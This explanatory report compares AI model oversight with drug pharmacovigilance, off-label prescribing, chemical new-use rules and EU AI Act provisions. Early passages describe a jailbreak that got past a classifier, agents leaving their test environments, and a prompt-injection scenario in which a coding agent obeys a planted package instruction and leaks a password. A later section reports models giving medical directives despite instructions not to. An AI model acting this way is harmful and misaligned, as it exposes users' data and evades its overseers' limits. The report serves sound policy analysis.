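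Limits that rely on a classifier can fail even when the weights are private. In mid-2026 a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". If 1% of attempts still got through and each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The real chance may be lower because Anthropic can close the accounts of people who keep trying. But unlike the mountains an altimeter helps pilots avoid, attackers look for ways around a safeguard, so Anthropic can't know how well the classifier will do against techniques that nobody has invented yet.

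Permissions are firmer than classifiers but not perfect, and in 2026 agents under test left their intended environments more than once.

The hardest failures to prevent come from permitted steps that cause harm in combination. Suppose the coding agent may read any file in a project and download software packages from the internet. An attacker hides an instruction in one of those packages. The agent follows it, reads a password in a settings file, and puts the password into the web address of its next download, which goes to the attacker's server. Each of the agent's steps is within its limits. With 20 permitted commands, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten, too many to test individually. Testers also can't test only at the limits and infer that everything within them is safe, as they do with an aircraft.

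The company can limit some combinations directly. The programmer Simon Willison calls an agent's ability to read private data, receive text from strangers and send information out the "lethal trifecta", because a stranger's text can trick the agent into sending out the data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. The company could, for example, cut off the internet for the rest of a session once the agent has opened a file of passwords. But programmers often keep passwords in their projects, and an agent that lost its connection whenever it opened one would fail at many jobs customers pay for.

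## How drug regulators find harms after approval

Even with tight limits on the coding agent, some of its harms will be found only after customers start using it. Drug regulators have assumed the same about medicines for more than 60 years. They approve a medicine when its benefits seem to outweigh its known risks, and they expect to learn of other risks later. Detecting and assessing those later harms is called pharmacovigilance.

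### What trials miss

Before a company can sell a new drug, it has to test it in trials, usually by giving it to some patients and a placebo or an older drug to others. Suppose that 3,000 people take the drug and that it causes liver failure in one person in 1,000. The chance that the trial includes at least one case is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

If a drug harms one person in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. If the drug harms one person in 10,000, the chance falls to about 26%. The first figure matches the rule of three, under which a trial of 3,000 people that finds no cases puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm at about 3 in 3,000, or one in 1,000.

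According to The Hospitalist, most of the pivotal trials behind US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Even if 1,000 patients took the drug, the chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 harm at least once would be 63%, and almost any harm that takes a year to develop would go undetected. Trials also often exclude vulnerable patients (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*). After approval, the drug reaches people with failing kidneys and people who already take several other medicines.

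Doctors may also see a case and not recognise that the drug caused it. Liver failure in a healthy 30-year-old stands out, but a heart attack in a 70-year-old does not. Suppose that 1% of patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and that the drug raises this to 1.1%, or one extra case per 1,000 people. With 1,500 patients in each group, researchers would expect 15 heart attacks without the drug and 16 or 17 with it, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. They would need about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Few companies could run such a trial, and patients who would benefit from the drug would have to wait years for the result.

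### Thalidomide

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as an over-the-counter sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries recommended it for morning sickness. The drug caused severe malformations, such as missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. No authority was collecting reports of such births. In 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and the obstetrician William McBride in Sydney separately linked the malformations to the drug, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that November.

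The malformations caused by thalidomide were so rare in other babies that individual doctors could notice the increase. If the drug had instead raised the rate of a common birth defect by half, it might have stayed on sale for many more years.

Governments responded by setting up systems to collect doctors' reports of suspected drug harms. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme, named after the reporting form, in 1964. In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) began to pool reports from different countries in what became VigiBase, its global database. Thalidomide later returned to use as a treatment for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer. In the US, patients who could become pregnant must take pregnancy tests and use contraception before a pharmacy will supply it.

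### From a suspicion to a new label

Drug monitoring systems still rely mainly on spontaneous reports, which doctors, pharmacists and patients send in when they suspect that a medicine caused harm. A usable report needs only a patient, a reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction, with no proof that the medicine was responsible. Most doctors and patients report voluntarily, but companies must pass on the reports they receive. In the European Union, companies have 15 days to do this for serious cases and 90 days for others.

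Staff then code each report. One patient may write that "my eyes went yellow" while a doctor writes "icterus", and both belong under jaundice. Regulators use a shared dictionary, MedDRA, which arranges reactions in levels from whole organ systems down to specific terms. The choice of level affects the results, as it would for a company sorting its coding agent's failures. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) reports that screening at the second most specific level has worked well. Another dictionary, WHODrug, links a drug's many brand names to its active ingredient.

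The coded reports go into very large databases:

| Database | Run for | Size |
|---|---|---|
| FAERS | the FDA | 32.8 million reports (March 2026) |
| VigiBase | the WHO | 44 million reports from 160 countries (January 2026) |
| EudraVigilance | the EU's regulators | 31.3 million reports on 17.9 million cases (end of 2025) |

These totals overlap because regulators share reports. EudraVigilance alone forwarded about 659,000 to the WHO in 2025. The FAERS figure comes from *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System* (Lakhan, 2026), which examined the system's public website on the day it launched. The system is replacing seven older FDA databases, which together handled about 6 million reports a year on products from vaccines to pet food.

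No one could read all these reports with equal care, so software looks for combinations of a medicine and a reaction that appear unusually often. Regulators call such a combination a signal if it deserves investigation. Assessors then read the individual reports, check the medical literature, and may ask the company for more data.

Very few potential signals are confirmed. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail that year. Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, 33 from the agency and 27 from national regulators. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led the committee to recommend new information for doctors and patients, and 12 needed only routine monitoring. One, about older people who went to hospital after receiving a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a full review of the vaccine. The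 other 21 were still open.

Companies found much less this way. Between 2018 and 2025, the EU ran a pilot in which companies screened EudraVigilance reports on some of their own products. They submitted 61 separate signals, and the committee eventually assessed one. The EU has since dropped the scheme.

### The proportional reporting ratio

The software's basic test is whether a reaction makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of all other drugs' reports. For example, if 20 of 400 reports on a new drug are about liver failure, compared with 500 of 100,000 reports on all other drugs, the shares are 5% and 0.5%.

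| | Liver failure | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Liver failure accounts for 5% of the new drug's reports and 0.5% of reports for the other drugs, so the PRR is 10. If the new drug had the same percentage as the other drugs, about two of its 400 reports would concern liver failure.

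Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the measure on Britain's Yellow Card data. They counted a combination as a signal if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from those expected if the drug and reaction were unrelated, and chance alone gives a value of 4 or more slightly less than 5% of the time. The liver failure example has a value of about 150. Researchers still use these thresholds, for instance in *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* (2026), a study of antibiotics in Japan.

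When Evans and colleagues applied the method to 15 newly marketed drugs, they found 481 signals. About 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, which suggests the method picks up real harms. Another 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses. An asthma drug, for example, attracts reports of asthma attacks because the people taking it have asthma. The remaining 17%, or about 82 signals, needed further investigation.

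Regulators have also tested whether this kind of screening saves time. PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring* describes a study in which the EMA ran a statistical method over its old data. In about 54% of the cases with a clinically important reaction, the method could have detected the problem earlier than routine monitoring did. Routine monitoring was as fast or faster in the other cases, and the agency recommended using both.

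### Why a signal is not a rate

A PRR of 10 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. The 20 reports also don't show how common the reaction is, because the database does not record how many people took the drug. Twenty cases would be a rate of one in 1,000 if 20,000 people took it and one in 50,000 if a million did, but the PRR would be 10 either way.

Most cases also go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). Each study looked intensively for reactions in a group of patients, which let the reviewers estimate the share that never reached a reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. At those rates, 20 reports could represent about 110 to 1,000 cases. Even severe reactions can go mostly unreported. In Canada, doctors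 reported only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel off, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

Underreporting distorts the PRR less than it distorts a simple count. If doctors failed to report 94% of every kind of reaction, each number in the table would shrink by the same proportion and the ratio would stay the same. The PRR becomes misleading when reporting is uneven. Suppose a newspaper story links the new drug to liver failure and 20 more patients send in reports. The drug then has 40 liver reports out of 420, and its PRR rises to 19 even though it is causing no more liver failure than before. If the story is about rashes and brings in 400 rash reports, liver failure falls to 20 reports out of 800 and the PRR drops to 5. A drug that doubled the risk of every reaction would have a PRR of about 1 for all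 of them.

Lawsuits, like news stories, can prompt more reports. FAERS holds about 356,000 reports on Zantac, a heartburn medicine that makers stopped selling in the US after tests found a probable carcinogen in it. Tens of thousands of users sued, and the publicity and litigation probably led to many of the reports.

Duplicate reports also inflate the counts, because a doctor, a patient and a company may all report the same case. Barrett and colleagues built software to find duplicates in VigiBase. Of the pairs of medicine reports it flagged, 54% were duplicates, compared with 41% for the method it was meant to improve on. It found between 40% and 86% of the known duplicates, depending on the country or agency that supplied them. Missing details make duplicates harder to find, and 38.5% of reports in FAERS do not give the patient's age.

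### Shrinking the small numbers

A database with 2,000 drugs and 10,000 kinds of reaction has 20 million possible combinations. Most have few or no reports, and some will look alarming by chance. If the expected number of reports for a combination is 0.1 and one arrives, the ratio of actual to expected reports is 10, the same as when 20 arrive and two were expected.

Bayesian methods deal with this by starting from the belief that the drug and the reaction are unrelated, and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase, uses a simple version. It adds a half to both the observed number of reports *O* and the expected number *E*, then takes a logarithm:

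IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

IC stands for information component. Without the logarithm, the effect on a raw ratio of 10 is easy to see:

| Observed reports | Expected reports | Raw ratio | Ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 9.8 |

The added halves change the ratio a lot when there is one report and hardly at all when there are 200. FDA scientists use a more elaborate method that estimates from the database how much to shrink each ratio.

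Shrinkage can delay the detection of a real signal when there are only a few reports. EMA's guidance warns of the same trade-off for thresholds in general, since low thresholds give assessors too many false signals and high ones delay the discovery of harms. It also reports that the choice of threshold affects performance more than the choice of statistic. Neither the threshold nor the statistic can correct for the effect of publicity on reporting or supply the missing number of patients who took the drug.

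### Rofecoxib

The weaknesses of reporting matter most when a drug makes an already common health problem more common. In May 1999 the FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that the US company Merck sold as Vioxx. Its main advantage over older painkillers was that it was gentler on the stomach.

By March 2000, Merck had the results of a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older drug, naproxen. Rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 20 people taking it had heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them.

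After many months of negotiation with the FDA, Merck added information about the heart attacks to the label in April 2002. The drug stayed on sale while Merck tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon, this time against a placebo. That trial had about 1,300 people in each group, and 46 of those taking rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, four and a half years after the VIGOR results.

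About 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx by the time Merck withdrew it in 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials in 2004 and concluded that the risk had been evident by the end of 2000. Merck disputed their analysis.

Spontaneous reports played little part in this. Many people who take painkillers for arthritis are old enough that a heart attack seems unsurprising, so their doctors had no particular reason to suspect the drug. The evidence came from trials and patient records, which show how many people took it.

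### Active surveillance

IntuitionLabs' *The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Explained* lists rofecoxib's withdrawal among those that preceded a 2007 US law strengthening the FDA's powers. The law let the agency order label changes and require companies to run studies after approval. It also directed the agency to build a system, which became Sentinel, to search health records for harms without waiting for reports.

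Insurers and health systems in Sentinel keep their own patient records, converted to a common format, instead of sending them to a central store. When the FDA wants to know whether one drug causes more bleeding than another, Sentinel's analysts write a program and send it to each partner. The partners run it and return summary figures, such as how many people started each drug, how many days they took it and how many went to hospital with bleeding. The agency can then calculate the rate of bleeding on each drug.

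An early use of Sentinel concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in October 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. Within about a year, the agency had received many reports of serious bleeding. But doctors may be less likely to report bleeding with warfarin, a risk they have known about for decades, than with a new drug. In 2012 the FDA announced that, in Sentinel's pilot data, bleeding rates did not appear to be higher with dabigatran than with warfarin.

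That first analysis did little to adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2014 the FDA published a more careful comparison of more than 134,000 older patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme. Patients on dabigatran had fewer strokes, less bleeding in the brain and fewer deaths, but more bleeding in the stomach and gut. The reports had therefore reflected a real harm but gave a misleading picture of the drug as a whole.

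Active surveillance relies on data that doctors and hospitals record largely to get paid, so it misses symptoms that never lead to a bill. Doctors may also give a new drug to healthier or sicker patients than those who get the old one, and analysts can adjust only for the differences they can see. Analysts must usually decide which harm to count before they begin, so Sentinel is best at checking harms that somebody already suspects. Barrett and colleagues note that individual case reports remain the main source of new suspicions.

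### How often new harms turn up

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of almost 12 years. In their 2017 study, they found 123 new safety events affecting 71 of the drugs (32%). The events included three withdrawals, 61 new or stronger boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety announcements. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early signs of benefit so that seriously ill patients can get a drug sooner. katheride's post *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, on a medical college's library site, reproduces the study's abstract.

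Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020 had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This share is higher than the one Downing and colleagues found, but the two studies are not directly comparable, because most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label's list of warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Only six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

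Harms also turned up more often when the FDA had asked companies to look for them. Twelve of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included a safety analysis had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active searching finds more harms. It could also mean that the FDA asked for safety analyses of the drugs it was already worried about.

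After most of these discoveries, the drug stays on sale but doctors use it differently. Regulators can add a warning, advise against use in certain patients, limit who may prescribe the drug, or order another study. Each quarter, FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists the signals that the agency is evaluating, with a reminder that a listing does not mean the drug has the risk. Withdrawal is rare, and happened to three of the 222 drugs in the study by Downing and colleagues.

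Finding and acting on harms after approval can also be slow. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers withdrawals from 1953 to 2013. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first published report of the harm was four years, and the median time from that report to the first withdrawal was three years. First reports have appeared sooner after launch in recent decades, but the time from report to withdrawal has not consistently shortened for drugs launched after 1960. Regulators and companies often acted on thin evidence, since case reports were the best evidence available in 71% of the withdrawals. That share fell to 35% for withdrawn drugs launched from 2000 to 2008, though there were only 26 of these drugs.

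### What the field relies on

Evidence about a drug can build up over years because the molecule stays the same. A rofecoxib tablet sold in 2004 had the same active ingredient as one sold in 1999, so researchers could combine data from patients who took it at any time in between. They can rely on this less with biological drugs, which living cells produce. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, a treatment for anaemia in kidney patients, replaced one of the stabilisers in the version it sold outside the US. The name stayed the same, but the earlier safety record no longer applied. Over the next few years, well over a hundred patients developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from making red blood cells. Investigators suspected the new formulation but never fully settled how it caused the reaction.

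Doses are also known, at least roughly. In the patient records that Graham and colleagues studied, the odds of serious heart disease were about 3.6 times as high for people taking more than 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day as for people taking celecoxib, a similar painkiller. At lower doses of rofecoxib, they were about 1.5 times as high. When harm increases with the dose, the drug is more likely to be the cause, and a regulator may be able to fix the problem by lowering the maximum dose.

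Doctors usually decide who gets a prescription medicine. They may notice a harm and report it to the regulator, and they can respond to a new warning by switching patients to something else. These safeguards are weaker for medicines sold without a prescription and for uses the regulator never approved.

Regulators can also act on the harms they find. The FDA can order a new warning on every packet sold in the US, and European regulators can suspend a product across the EU. Their authority ends at their borders, and 179 of the 462 products that Onakpoya and colleagues studied were withdrawn in only one country. Inside those borders, a withdrawal takes effect within weeks or months, because patients run out of tablets and have to go back to a pharmacy. Withdrawing an AI model would not stop people who have already downloaded its weights from using it, because they never need another copy.

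## Off-label use and uses nobody approved

Drug regulators can withdraw a medicine, but while it is on sale they mostly let doctors decide what to use it for. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses and lists them on its label. Prescribing it for anything else is called off-label prescribing, which is legal and very common. The company that turned the chat assistant into a coding agent did much the same with a model.

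### How off-label prescribing works

FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* describes several forms of off-label use. A doctor may prescribe a chemotherapy for a cancer not on its label, give a patient two tablets a day when the FDA approved one, or give a drug as a liquid when the approved form is a capsule. The agency has not determined that the drug is safe and effective for any of these uses. Trazodone, for example, is approved as an antidepressant, but many doctors prescribe it for sleep.

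The FDA regulates products and has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine, as the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* explains. Drug makers, however, may generally promote a drug only for its approved uses. In 2004 Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $430 million for promoting the epilepsy drug gabapentin for other conditions. Companies may still answer doctors' questions about unapproved uses, and in 2012 a US appeals court overturned a salesman's conviction for off-label promotion on free speech grounds.

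A company can't advertise a new use for a drug until the FDA approves that use, which gives the company a reason to run trials. That reason largely disappears once the patent expires and cheap copies take most of the sales.

David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that 21% of US prescriptions for a sample of common drugs were off-label, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* put the share at 25%, using data from 2016 to 2021. Doctors can adopt new uses quickly. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites a finding that off-label use made up as much as 43% of prescriptions within six months of a drug's approval.

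Off-label use seems to be riskier on average than approved use. Tewodros Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed 46,021 patients in Québec and found that the rate of adverse drug events was 44% higher for off-label use, after adjusting for age, other illnesses and other medicines. The extra risk was concentrated in uses with weak evidence, while off-label uses with strong evidence had about the same rate as approved uses.

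A smaller Italian study, *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, found no such difference among 230 children. Adverse reactions followed 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of the others. But only 71 prescriptions were linked to reactions, so the study could not rule out a difference as large as the one in Québec.

### Fen-phen and propranolol

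The FDA had approved fenfluramine and phentermine separately as appetite suppressants for short-term use. A 1992 study of 121 patients suggested that the two worked well together, and doctors began to prescribe the combination, known as fen-phen, often for many months. The FDA had never approved the combination. In 1996 US doctors wrote more than 18 million prescriptions for the two drugs.

In July 1997, doctors at the Mayo Clinic and in North Dakota reported unusual heart valve disease in 24 women who had taken fen-phen for an average of about a year. The FDA then collected heart scans of 291 patients, most without symptoms, and about 30% of the scans were abnormal. The makers withdrew fenfluramine that September. Later studies with comparison groups found lower rates but confirmed the damage.

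Fenfluramine had been on sale in the US since 1973. The damage it did to heart valves went unnoticed partly because few people had taken it for long, so its safety record provided little evidence about the risks of the way doctors used it in the 1990s. It returned in 2020 as a treatment for a severe childhood epilepsy, at lower doses and with regular heart scans.

Propranolol shows the benefits of the same freedom. In Bordeaux, Christine Léauté-Labrèze and colleagues gave this old heart drug to a child with a heart condition who also had a large haemangioma, a growth of blood vessels in the skin. The growth began to fade the next day. In 2008 they reported similar results in 11 children, and doctors elsewhere soon copied them. In a later trial of 460 infants, the growth cleared or nearly cleared in 60% of those on the best treatment schedule, compared with 4% of those on placebo. The FDA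 approved this use in 2014.

Harold DeMonaco and colleagues (2006) found that practising clinicians had discovered 57% of 143 new uses that emerged over five years for drugs the FDA had approved in 1998. A ban on unapproved uses would have stopped doctors from prescribing fen-phen, but would also have cut off a major source of new treatments.

### Notice before a new use of a chemical

US chemical law is stricter about some new uses. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designate a use of a chemical as a "significant new use". The agency must do this by rule, after considering factors such as the expected production volume and how much the use would increase people's exposure.

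A company that wants to make, import or process the chemical for that use must notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance. The company may not start until the agency has reviewed the notice and made a determination, according to EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2023). The agency can then prohibit or limit the use. EPA's *Filing a Significant New Use Notice (SNUN) under TSCA* adds that one company's notice doesn't clear the use for others, who must file their own until the agency amends the rule.

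The EPA's standard wording for these rules includes an option that covers any use other than the one the company originally described, so the agency does not have to anticipate every dangerous use.

A company might rush to start a use before a rule takes effect and then argue that the use is no longer new, so the EPA sets a cut-off date. PolicyRisk's *EPA Proposes 90-Day Alerts for New Chemical Uses* describes a proposal with a cut-off date of 3 November 2025. A company that started a listed use on or after that date would have to stop once the final rule took effect.

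This works because fairly few companies handle any one chemical in bulk, and those companies know what they are making it for. Under a similar rule for medicines, the Bordeaux doctors would have had to wait for a regulator before treating their second patient.

### A product with no label

A use can be off-label only if there is a label. A general-purpose model has terms of service that forbid some uses, but nobody has approved the rest. A drug company would break the law by telling the public to try its pill for anything, while AI developers advertise their models for this kind of broad use.

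Off-label prescribing also relies on a trained person who knows the patient, can look up the evidence, and may lose their licence for serious mistakes. A chatbot's user needs no qualifications, and someone who types in their symptoms depends on the product itself for the judgement a prescriber would provide.

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the FDA's Aldo Badano had listed defining a generative AI product's intended use as one of the agency's scientific challenges, because people can put anything in and get almost anything out.

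### Medical advice from chatbots

Under US law, software becomes a medical device when its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. A developer can therefore usually keep a general chatbot from being regulated as a device by saying it isn't for medical use. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. ChatGPT Health connects to users' medical records and helps them understand test results, but OpenAI says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The company also says doctors helped shape how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician, which is close to what a triage nurse does.

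In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could keep a model from acting as a medical device. They told 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 that the models were decision-support tools without FDA authorisation and must not give specific directives, especially in emergencies. They then asked for advice in five clinical scenarios, covering preventive care and emergencies such as cardiac arrest and stroke, and ran each scenario five times.

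The models' final answers on preventive care followed the instructions. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's gave specific diagnosis or treatment advice that would make software a medical device. Adding 48 examples from FDA guidance to the prompt did not change the overall rates. The researchers had also prepared a jailbreak, a plea from a desperate hospital intern, but in most cases the models gave device-like advice without it.

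Breaking these rules could save a life, for example when a model tells a bystander to inject adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems generous, because in one of them Llama-3 recommended aspirin for a stroke, and doctors normally withhold aspirin until a scan has ruled out bleeding in the brain.

Newer models may follow such instructions better, and the rules have changed too. The National Law Review reports that under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, giving advice on time-critical decisions no longer makes software a device. The agency also said it would not enforce its rules against some software that gives a single recommendation. But the exemption is for software that supports health professionals, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, so it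 would not cover a product intended to diagnose patients directly.

A test of ChatGPT Health gives a better idea of the harm that unapproved use could cause. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 60 patient cases written for the test, each run in 16 variations. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, the system advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. For a patient with suicidal thoughts, it showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal test results.

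The 64 answers covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 mistakes concerned the asthma attack. The system made no such mistake in 128 further answers about textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT Health can repeatedly miss a serious emergency, but not that it misses half of all emergencies. OpenAI did not need the FDA's approval to launch the product.

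### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. It describes its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, as a basis for discussion, not a change of policy. The agency would assess the finished device, not the general model inside it. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper doesn't settle which uses of generative AI count as devices, so it may not apply to general chatbots.

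For products that count as medical devices, the FDA is considering tests modelled on how doctors are assessed. One would check whether a device stays within its scope when users try to lead it elsewhere, and a device that refused too much would also do badly. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, reports that the FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would make no difference.

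Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the paper doesn't explain how manufacturers should set the design requirements that would determine the pass marks. A design basis is meant to fill that gap. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health providers' associations want the makers held responsible because the makers are best placed to evaluate the tools. This would reverse the arrangement for off-label drugs, where the doctor takes much of the responsibility.

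### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, technical documents, and sales and promotional material. Because advertising counts, a provider can't safely disclaim a use in the small print while promoting the system for it.

The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, must assess the risks of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026.

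Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If a recruitment firm sets up the coding agent to rank job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the company that built the agent must give the firm the necessary information and help. But the builder does not have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly stated in advance that nobody may turn the agent into a high-risk system.

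The duty to consider foreseeable misuse applies only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intends. A provider that rules out medical use will probably not have to assess the risk that millions of people will ask its chatbot about chest pain, however predictable that is. Those users have no duties either, because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

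The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models inside these systems. Developers must document the tasks a model is meant for and inform companies that build on it. Developers of the most capable models must also assess large-scale risks, whatever the model's intended purpose.

*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that a general model keeps other abilities after a company fine-tunes it for one medical task, and that these abilities conflict with the way EU device law expects manufacturers to manage risk.

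### Which rules could carry over

Regulators could ask developers to record new uses, which is easier for a model on a company's own servers than for a drug. Eguale and colleagues could compare off-label and approved uses because the Québec doctors' software required a reason for each prescription, which most prescribing systems don't. OpenAI got its figure of 230 million by analysing conversations with identifying details removed. A developer could use the same method to publish its model's most common uses and say which it had tested. The developer would learn less about uses inside other companies' products, and nothing about uses of copies that people run themselves.

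Duties to gather evidence could increase as use increases. US drug regulation already works this way to a limited extent for children, who often received drugs that companies had tested only in adults. Since 2003 the FDA has been able to require paediatric studies of many drugs that a substantial number of children are likely to take.

In China, a law in force since 2022 requires doctors to have evidence for an off-label use and the patient's consent before prescribing it. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* cites one hospital's obstetrics department, where the share of inpatient off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 30% to 9% within a year. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

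For chatbots, the duty would have to fall on developers, because most users can't judge clinical evidence. The duty could depend on how many people use a model for a purpose and how much harm a mistake could do. With 230 million users a week, an error that seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them would harm 2,300 people a week. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 representative tests without a failure to rule out an error rate that high with 95% confidence.

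Limits on promotion would be harder to transfer to AI, because a regulator can't sensibly forbid a company from calling a general-purpose model general. But it could require evidence for specific claims, so that a developer that advertised help with test results would have to show that its model explains them accurately. That would preserve the incentive that leads drug companies to run trials. Some developers might respond by advertising less and letting users discover the medical uses.

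Advance notice would suit deliberate decisions by companies, such as launching a health product or connecting an agent to a hospital's prescribing system, because the company knows its plans beforehand and a regulator could list such uses in advance. The EPA's broader option, which covers every use except those the company has described, would work for a narrow system like Nolla's acne service. For a general-purpose model, that option would require a notice for nearly everything people do with the model.

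No notice rule could cover individual users, who invent new uses just by typing. So many people might also take up a use that it would be hard to stop by the time a regulator had written a rule. A cut-off date like the EPA's could at least stop companies from building products around the new use while the regulator was deciding.

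## Monitoring models after release

Individual users won't announce new uses in advance, so developers and regulators have to find out about them afterwards. No system for monitoring AI models is as large as the one for reporting drug harms, but companies, researchers and governments run several smaller ones.

### Harm reports and capability reports

A harm report describes something that went wrong. It might record that the coding agent deleted a customer's live database on a certain date. A capability report describes something people have found a model can do. It might record that the agent's model, with a new scaffold and $200 of computing, broke into 14 of 20 practice servers.

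A drug safety signal usually begins with an injured patient, whereas people can learn about a model's new ability before it injures anyone, often because a researcher or hobbyist has posted the result online.

Capability reports are easier to check than reports of drug side effects. A single case of liver failure in someone taking a drug may be a coincidence, so assessors have to compare large numbers of reports. An engineer with the same model, prompt and scaffold can repeat a break-in 20 times in an afternoon, and one success is enough to show that the model can do it. Unlike a side-effect report, though, a detailed account of how a model broke into servers would help attackers, so some capability reports would have to stay confidential, at least for a while.

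### Finding patterns in usage logs

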